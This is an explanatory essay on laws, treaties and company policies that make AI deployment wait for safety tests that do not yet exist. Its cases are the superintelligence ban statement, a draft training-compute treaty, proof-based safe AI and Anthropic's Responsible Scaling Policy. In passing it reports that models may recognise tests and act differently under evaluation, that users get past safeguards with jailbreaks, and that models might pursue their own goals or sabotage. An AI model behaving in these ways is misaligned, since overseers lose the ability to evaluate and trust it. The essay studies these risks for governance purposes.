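# Making permission to deploy depend on safety tests that do not yet exist

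## What it means to require a test that nobody can yet run

Governments often require evidence that a technology is safe before they allow its sale or use. A drug company runs clinical trials before it sells a medicine. The builder of a nuclear power station presents a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In these cases the testing method usually exists before the product does. But some laws, treaties, company policies and campaigns make permission depend on a method that nobody yet has. Several current proposals for artificial intelligence do this, as did older rules on medicines, weapons, nuclear power, genetics and voting.

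Such a rule makes a permission or a duty depend on reaching an assurance milestone, which is a stated ability to test, verify or prove safety. ("Assurance" here means evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Waiting for a milestone differs from failing a test. The maker of a car that fails a crash test knows what the test demands, can strengthen the frame and can come back next month. The failure is also evidence that this particular car is dangerous. Where no adequate test exists, a perfectly safe product stays off the market along with a dangerous one, and no change to the product will help. Someone must first do research of unknown cost and length, and often nobody in particular has a duty to do it.

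Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in roughly this position. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, made a stronger statement in July 2026, warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). No industry offers guarantees, so the report's point about quantifiable assurance is probably more useful.

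Developers already run many evaluations, meaning tests of what a system can do or tends to do, and companies and governments partly rely on them in decisions about release. But a good result implies little about how a system will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and may behave differently in each.

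*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one attempt to develop the missing tests. Before release, a developer simulates the situations a model will meet and predicts how often it will misbehave. After release, the developer compares that prediction with what users encounter. This is an improvement because an evaluation can be publicly shown to be wrong. Models that use outside tools remain the hardest case, since a faithful simulation may have to reconstruct files and services that change as the model acts on them.

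### The five parts of a condition

Any rule that waits for a milestone has to answer five questions, though the people who draft one often leave some of them blank.

1. Whom does the rule bind? This is the regulated party: the firm, agency or state whose activity the rule restricts.
2. What does it forbid? It might be research, training, sale, or one particular use.
3. What must someone show?
4. Who has the authority to declare that they have shown it? This is the certifier.
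5. What happens if nobody has shown it by a given date?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulating companies whose training runs exceed a threshold of computation, then 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It uses computation as a proxy for danger because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The proposal would eventually forbid release without a regulator's authorisation. To get it, the company would have to show through independent tests that the model and its safeguards are "acceptably safe and secure". Government institutes and standards bodies were still developing those tests when Belfield wrote. If the results fell short of that standard, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model. The proposal sets no deadline and no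 limit on how often the regulator could repeat these demands.

Drafters most easily forget to specify who the certifier is. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the doctrine that serious risks should be regulated by default and that whoever proposes the risky activity must prove it acceptable, but concedes that the literature on this doctrine has rarely addressed who decides whether the proof is good enough. One well-known statement of the doctrine calls for "independent review" without naming a reviewer.

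*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) describes a 1984 American law on hazardous waste that shows how much deadlines can matter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had gone about a decade without issuing proper disposal standards, so Congress set dates on which dumping each category of waste on land would become illegal unless the agency had issued a treatment standard for it. The agency met every deadline. The disposal industry stood to lose its business, so it had reason to give the agency the information it needed and not to obstruct it.

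The waste deadlines worked because of what happened by default if the EPA missed them. Under some other permit schemes, a permit issues automatically when the agency misses its deadline, so the agency may be content to miss it. It is less clear how far the waste example applies to a science that does not yet exist. The EPA faced an enormous regulatory workload, and a deadline can speed up a slow agency more easily than it can speed up a discovery.

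### Four ways a milestone can be missing

Sometimes there is no known method, and this accounts for much of the difficulty with AI. Verification means checking that a specific claim about a system is true, by inspection, measurement or mathematical proof. For large models, inspection mostly fails. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that the techniques for looking inside a model rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

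A test method may also exist without an agreed pass mark. Suppose that deployment simulation worked perfectly and predicted one seriously harmful answer in every two million. That result would not settle whether the rate is acceptable, and there is no established way to validate an AI developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Other fields have settled such questions by setting a threshold. Under Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure on toxic chemicals, a cancer risk is insignificant if a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case in 100,000 people. Officials chose that threshold rather than finding it by experiment, and it gave firms a target.

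Even when a test has a method and a pass mark, there may be no organisation competent to apply them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance that outside auditors might provide about an AI company. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels infeasible for now, for organisational as well as technical reasons. The field still needs more auditors, a scheme for accrediting them, and a body to audit the auditors.

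The last kind of gap appears when the milestone is a state of opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, for instance, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe. That phrase leaves open which scientists count, how many are needed, and whether a survey, a vote or a committee report would settle the matter. The UN panel is one body that might report what experts agree on, but its stated purpose is to supply shared evidence to governments, which falls short of certifying anything. It also has to satisfy both governments and scientists. Tony Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want assessments that take account of politics, that scientists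 need freedom from politics to produce credible ones, and that institutions lose their authority when they lose this balance.

A single condition can have all four gaps at once, and closing one tends to expose the next.

### One product under three rules

Suppose an AI agent called Steward runs a town's waterworks with no human operator. It does well on ordinary days, but on some rare day it might put far too much chlorine in the water, and nobody has a method for estimating how often this would happen.

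Under a prohibited-until rule, no waterworks may install Steward until the certifier declares that such a method exists and that Steward has passed. If the research never succeeds, no waterworks can ever install it. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature used similar wording, holding that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* identifies the charter as apparently the first international recognition of the strong precautionary principle.

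An allowed-until rule reverses the default, so any waterworks may install Steward today. Once a test method exists, Steward must pass or be removed. If the research never succeeds, Steward can stay in use indefinitely. Its maker therefore has little reason to want the method and some reason to hope that nobody finds it.

Under a participation rule, the maker hands Steward to a government laboratory for, say, sixty days. The laboratory runs the tests it has, and the maker may then sell Steward regardless of the result. The laboratory learns something, and the lack of a test method does not delay the sale. The rule does not keep an unsafe Steward out of the waterworks, though a damning result might deter buyers or insurers.

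Existing law has rough equivalents of these. Cranor, a philosopher who writes on toxic substances, distinguishes laws that require a manufacturer to test a product and demonstrate its safety to an agency before sale from laws that only require the manufacturer to notify the agency. American law on industrial chemicals, as Sachs described it in 2011, resembled an allowed-until rule: a chemical could stay on sale unless the EPA proved an "unreasonable risk". In thirty-five years the agency had restricted five chemicals under that standard. The European Union's rule for chemicals made in quantity was "No Data, No Market", which prohibits sale until the manufacturer submits results. But the European rule required tests that toxicologists already knew how to run, which makes it an easier case than a rule requiring tests that do not yet exist.

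### How the goalposts move

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as meeting the milestone after parties have begun to work towards it. This can happen in three ways.

A regulator may raise the standard once somebody has met it. Suppose the maker of Steward proves that Steward gives fewer than one dangerous dose in a million days of operation, and the regulator then asks for fewer than one in ten million. This looks like bad faith to the maker, and sometimes it will be. But the regulator can also have honest reasons. If Steward had learned to recognise the test, for example, the first result would be much weaker evidence than everyone had thought, and approval under the old standard would not show that Steward was safe. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the regulator is acting in good faith.

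The standard may also drop when it proves hard to meet. A regulator that wanted an estimate of rare failures might, after years of complaints that nobody can produce one, accept two weeks in a simulator without incident. The change can also be subtler. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This shifted the question from what the models could do to how well the safeguards would hold. Whether the new standard is lower or only different depends on the safeguards.

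The product can also change while the test stays the same. If Steward gets an update, or an engineer connects it to a second system, last year's certificate no longer describes the product in use. This is a serious problem for AI because a small change in how people use a model can alter the test result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that testing a bare model gave a misleading picture of the same model working as an agent. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

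### The argument for and the argument against

The case for prohibited-until rules begins with who should bear the burden of proof. A firm that puts Steward in a waterworks takes the profit and spreads the risk over people who never agreed to it. If harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, lawsuits afterwards will not repair it. Sachs argues that in such cases it is reasonable to make the firm justify the risk beforehand, and to err on the side of restricting something safe rather than permitting something dangerous.

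Another argument, which bears more directly on missing tests, concerns incentives. Somebody has to pay for knowledge about risk. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argued that American environmental law discouraged firms from paying, because it did not require them to study the harm they might do and burdened them with extra regulation if they studied it. The record on chemicals fits this argument. By Sachs's count, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered American commerce. A ban reverses the incentive, because the firm needs the data in order to sell.

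Proposition 65 is the best evidence that such a requirement can work. It requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to a listed chemical unless they can show that the risk is insignificant, and a business that misjudges the risk faces stiff penalties. A state agency may set an exposure level that counts as safe, so industry had a reason to help the agency set one. Karkkainen reports that nearly three hundred such standards were set, far faster and more cheaply than by the conventional route. Critics have called the law draconian, and few others have copied it.

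This shows that a harsh default can produce data, but not that it can produce a method. The chemical firms knew what a toxicity study was and had avoided commissioning one, whereas Steward's maker could spend heavily and still find no method. Sachs accepts that even extensive testing may not settle some questions, such as the effects of very low doses, and that the default restriction then stays.

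In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Keeping Steward out leaves the town with human operators, who also make mistakes with chlorine. Sachs answers that some default is unavoidable, and that a legislature can let the firm prove that benefits outweigh risks. This seems right for a product that somebody can assess, but it helps much less when nobody can estimate the risks. A prohibited-until rule may then amount to a permanent ban that its drafters never had to defend as one. The rule may also fail to encourage research, since a firm that earns well from an older product might prefer to stall.

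The other danger is that the ban ends because the certifier accepts a bad test. Pressure on the certifier grows with each year of waiting, and a weak method that already exists is easier to adopt than a strong one that still has to be developed. The town would then get Steward with a certificate, and might well watch it less closely than it would without one. A defender of the ban can reply that researchers learn something even from a weak test, and that they would never have begun the research without the ban. Both sides are predicting how firms and certifiers behave over years of waiting, and those predictions have to be checked against cases.

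## A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

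The early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with them. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. A July 2026 copy of the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

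The proposed ban is a prohibited-until rule, but most of the rule's five parts are unspecified. It does not specify who is regulated, though presumably every company and government is. It forbids development as well as release, which makes it much stricter than Belfield's proposal for authorising models before they go on sale. But the ban applies to an outcome, and a developer may not know beforehand whether a training run will produce superintelligence.

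Scientists have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so they have to agree before there is a system to test. The evidence would have to be about methods, perhaps tried on weaker systems, and a plan for using them. The statement doesn't specify who would certify the agreement or how to measure consensus or buy-in. It also sets no end date, so the ban stays if scientists never agree.

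Even the statement's supporters describe the milestone differently. When he signed, Bengio wrote that scientists must determine how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to demanding a guarantee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a request for "adequate safety measures". The Center for AI Safety, summarising the accompanying poll, wrote of superintelligence being "proven safe and controllable". Researchers could easily meet Russell's standard and still fall well short of Bengio's.

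Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that the statement gave no idea how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people have to establish that they share a goal before anyone will work out the details. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This seems a fair defence of a petition, but it supports the clause on lifting the ban less well, since those campaigners never offered to allow child labour once it passed a test. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence for ever. The "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

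### From a petition to a treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have tried to supply the details of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter paper under the same title at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), as an illustration of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice. The treaty would bind countries, led by the United States and China, whereas the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work through American law.

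The treaty would limit the computation used in training, so that nobody has to recognise superintelligence in advance. Like Belfield, the drafters use computation as a stand-in for danger. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, while training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models.

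A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think the ban would fail without it.

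The paper and the treaty give different answers about when the ban should end. The paper suggests several possible grounds:

- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) with a record, over years, of solving its problems
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
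- a development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution

Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This improves on the petition because outsiders can inspect a track record. But Scher and colleagues don't specify details such as how many years would be enough or what would count as a solved problem.

The treaty has no end date, and its articles on training limits, technical reviews, amendment and withdrawal contain no test that would end the ban. In effect, the ban would end when the United States and China both wanted it to. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that can amend the treaty only by consensus, so each could veto a looser limit. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but the ban would continue if the conference reached no agreement.

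Tightening the limits would be much easier than relaxing them. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. The body could also test models trained within the limits, mainly to find out whether such models were becoming dangerous. The drafters see the difficulty of relaxing the rules as a strength because they expect commercial and political pressure to relax them too early.

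It is less clear who would do the research that might end the ban. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research, among others, but none for solving alignment. AI companies would have much to gain if the ban ended, but ending it would require the agreement of two governments as well as a scientific result. A company cannot easily justify years of spending on research if it might succeed and still not be allowed to proceed.

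### Mathematical proof as the milestone

Tegmark also proposed a more exact condition, with Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Powerful AI would run only if it carried a mathematical proof that it met a safety specification. Computer chips would check the proof and block any software without one. The proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One program that can check proofs across mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the software and the proof, and people would have to trust only the checker, a small program that follows fixed rules.

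Tegmark and Omohundro compare a proof requirement to drug approval, which gives companies a reason to pay for clinical trials, and expect the requirement to draw similar investment into AI safety. But unlike clinical trials, parts of the proof scheme do not yet exist. They do not expect anyone to prove much directly about a large neural network, because its workings look too messy, so they hope other AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

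A group that includes Tegmark, Bengio and Russell later set out what such a guarantee would need. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either by proving it outright or by putting an upper limit on the probability of failure.

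Engineers could plausibly build a world model, a specification and a verifier for Steward, the AI agent that runs a town's waterworks. The world model would cover pipes, pumps and the chemistry of chlorine. The specification might be that chlorine at every tap stays below a fixed concentration. The verifier could then block any command without a proof that it would keep chlorine within that limit, and nobody would need to understand how Steward chose its commands.

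The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system will behave. For a proof covering a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand.

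A superintelligence would affect people and economies as well as physical systems such as pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and in a form humans can inspect. They suggest that the model should instead allow for a wide range of possible behaviour. Writing the safety specification may be even harder. Even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a great deal of knowledge about what happens to people who take the advice. A simpler substitute may fail once a capable system starts optimising against it. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which the group would ideally leave to "collective deliberation".

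They nevertheless have a good argument against relying on tests alone. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. Any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others examine those assumptions.

Progress on the verifier has been fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify a single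 operating-system kernel, seL4. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro named writing verifiable code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps, so these proofs remove a large part of the difficulty they described.

But the proofs are about code, not how a learned model behaves. A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That property can be defined exactly without a model of human beings. Steward's control software could be free of memory errors and still pass on a well-formed order for too much chlorine.

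In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the related point that finding bugs in ordinary software by formalising it does not establish that the code is correct. They work for a verification company, and they welcome a case in which an Anthropic engineer used Claude to formalise a set of programming tools and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

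If a law required "formal proof of safety" but let the developer write the specification, the developer could prove something easy. The law could instead require proof that a superintelligence will never harm anyone, but nobody currently knows how to write that down as a theorem.

### How the gene-editing summits handled consensus

Biologists have already tried a condition that required both safety and agreement. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable edits clinically until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They asked for regular review but did not say who would decide whether either condition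 had been met.

The consensus condition soon weakened. In 2017 a committee of the American academies listed criteria for allowing clinical trials, which included continuing public participation but not prior consensus. In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls. The summit's organisers condemned the work as irresponsible, but also called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Their criteria for it included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", which is a much weaker requirement than society's agreement.

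Some scientists tried to restore the condition in a more workable form. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) proposed a complete halt for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then permit a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad consensus among its own people. The halt would therefore have an end date, and each country would judge for itself whether the conditions had been met. The third summit, in London in 2023, still found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", citing inadequate governance and unmet standards of safety and efficacy. Its organisers called for further public debate but did not make consensus a formal test again.

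The technical condition thus outlasted the social one. One likely reason is that scientists could describe the safety data they wanted, such as evidence that an edit had not caused unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, but nobody had a way to find out whether society agreed. For the superintelligence statement, nobody has a way to find out whether either condition has been met. The summits also had no means of enforcement, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for practising medicine illegally.

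### Can anyone meet the condition?

One objection is that the condition amounts to a permanent ban. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody could prove an advanced AI was safe, even if it was. The argument rests partly on an intuition that proving anything interesting about a very complex system is probably impossible, which looks less persuasive now that Claude can prove properties of large amounts of real code. It also rests on the point that a proof about a physical system depends on current physics and on an environment that nobody can fully predict, which is still true.

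Supporters can reply that the statement asks for consensus, which does not need proof. Engineers agree, without a mathematical proof, that airliners are safe enough. This reply works if scientists apply something like Russell's standard, but under Bengio's the critics may well be right. A supporter could also accept the objection and argue that if nobody can ever find good grounds for confidence, nobody should build superintelligence. That position is consistent but has drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues agree would include the loss of beneficial AI capabilities.

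A second worry is that a minority of scientists could block permission indefinitely. "Broad" consensus presumably means less than unanimous, but the exact threshold would matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If consensus required nine in ten experts to put the chance below 10 percent, this group would have fallen short, with only about six in ten doing so. Critics can call this a veto for pessimists. Supporters can answer that a field has not agreed on safety when more than a third of its members see such a danger, and that protecting the people exposed to the risk should not depend on most scientists being worried.

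Public buy-in raises the same difficulty. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. A later poll of Americans could show that their opinion had changed, but not whether people in Brazil or Kenya accepted a risk they would share.

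The most practical objection is that rivals will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without wider enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a global ban, under a treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Member states could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those in countries that never joined.

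Ball worries that enforcement on this scale would need a global body with essentially unchecked power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the enforcement system, but think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone can control it, which they elsewhere consider unlikely with current methods. Their stronger argument is the risk of extinction, but it persuades only people who already think that risk is substantial.

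By their account, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called on countries to rein in the AI race. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

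## Anthropic's promise to pause until its safeguards were ready

A company can restrict itself without waiting for a treaty. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic described the policy as a public pledge not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

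In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Nine months later it paused anyway, on terms it set itself.

### What the policy required

Anthropic built the policy out of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a stricter set of safeguards before it could continue. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It was also meant to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

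The policy depended on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The company therefore certified its own compliance.

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it could not easily specify safeguards for models several generations away and had hoped to fill in the details as it learned more. Leaving the higher levels undefined was sensible in 2023, when language models did little besides chat, but it meant that Anthropic had promised to pause until it met a standard it had not yet written.

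The promise also had an exception. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but add that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding.

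Even the levels that Anthropic did define relied partly on a test that it did not have. The 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold safety margin in scale, so that an evaluation would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, published in the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal, and for the models of 2024 it probably was, but the missing test was an early sign of later problems.

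### What happened at level 3

The policy worked best at ASL-3. Anthropic had to stop people from getting help with weapons even when they tried to trick the model, and in October 2024 it published its plans for doing so.

Access controls would vary the safeguards by customer. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, would read each request. Another would score the answer as the main model wrote it, so that the system could intervene partway through. Slower monitoring would follow, with a small model scanning conversations and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and retrain the classifiers to resist them.

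Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company says its policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate input and output classifiers, at a reasonable cost. Some rivals then introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. This is fairly good evidence that a defined milestone can push companies to build safeguards, but it comes from the company that made the promise, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without that milestone.

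ASL-3 was also a relatively easy case. Engineers already knew how to train classifiers, and they could test their own system by attacking it. Most of the work was improving a known method, whereas the higher levels might need methods that nobody had invented.

Anthropic also loosened the ASL-3 security standard slightly in the same month that it declared the standard met. The earlier version of the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to stop, but version 2.2, from May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but it made the standard easier to meet.

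### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no commitment to pause if the company cannot keep risks acceptable. The first reason Anthropic gave for the change concerned the safety tests.

Anthropic had hoped that evaluations would show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, models came close to the thresholds and the company could not tell whether they had crossed them, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests measured knowledge, and passing them did not show that the risk was high either.

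Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Because of this delay, a trial can hardly ever show that a new model is safe, since the new model may help would-be weapon makers even if the older one tested did not. A trial that finds the older model gives substantial help might still show that the new one is dangerous, because a more capable model without extra safeguards probably gives substantial help too.

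Much the same happened with AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it took the cautious step of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 then removed both the threshold and the commitment to write an affirmative case. The remaining threshold was higher and required a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

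Security was another obstacle. A report by RAND, an American research institute, sets out grades for how well a company protects its model weights. At the top grade, SL5, a company could withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND called this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited the remark to illustrate how hard the higher levels might be. But according to Williams and Freund, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, one grade lower, and the rewritten policy turned SL4 from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. RAND's remark is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does not show that SL4 was impossible. SL4 may well have been too expensive, however, for one company acting alone.

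Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. But ambiguous results made a weak case for action, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. When a company drops a condition openly, outsiders at least know it is gone. If Anthropic had made ASL-4 easy to meet, each new model's compliance would have meant very little. But neither dropping the condition nor weakening it would have held back a dangerous model.

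In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals. Anthropic states that these goals are not hard commitments, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it has failed to achieve them.

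By May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy seven times.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets up the safety levels and implies a pause if safeguards are late |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; broader exception for less careful rivals |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
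| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the implied pause and the undefined higher levels |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

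Some of these changes made the policy stricter or clearer. What they have in common is that Anthropic could make each of them itself.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics saw the rewrite as Anthropic abandoning a promise that had become too burdensome. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, listed among the company's failings that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost it money, including strict biological safeguards and a dispute with the Pentagon.

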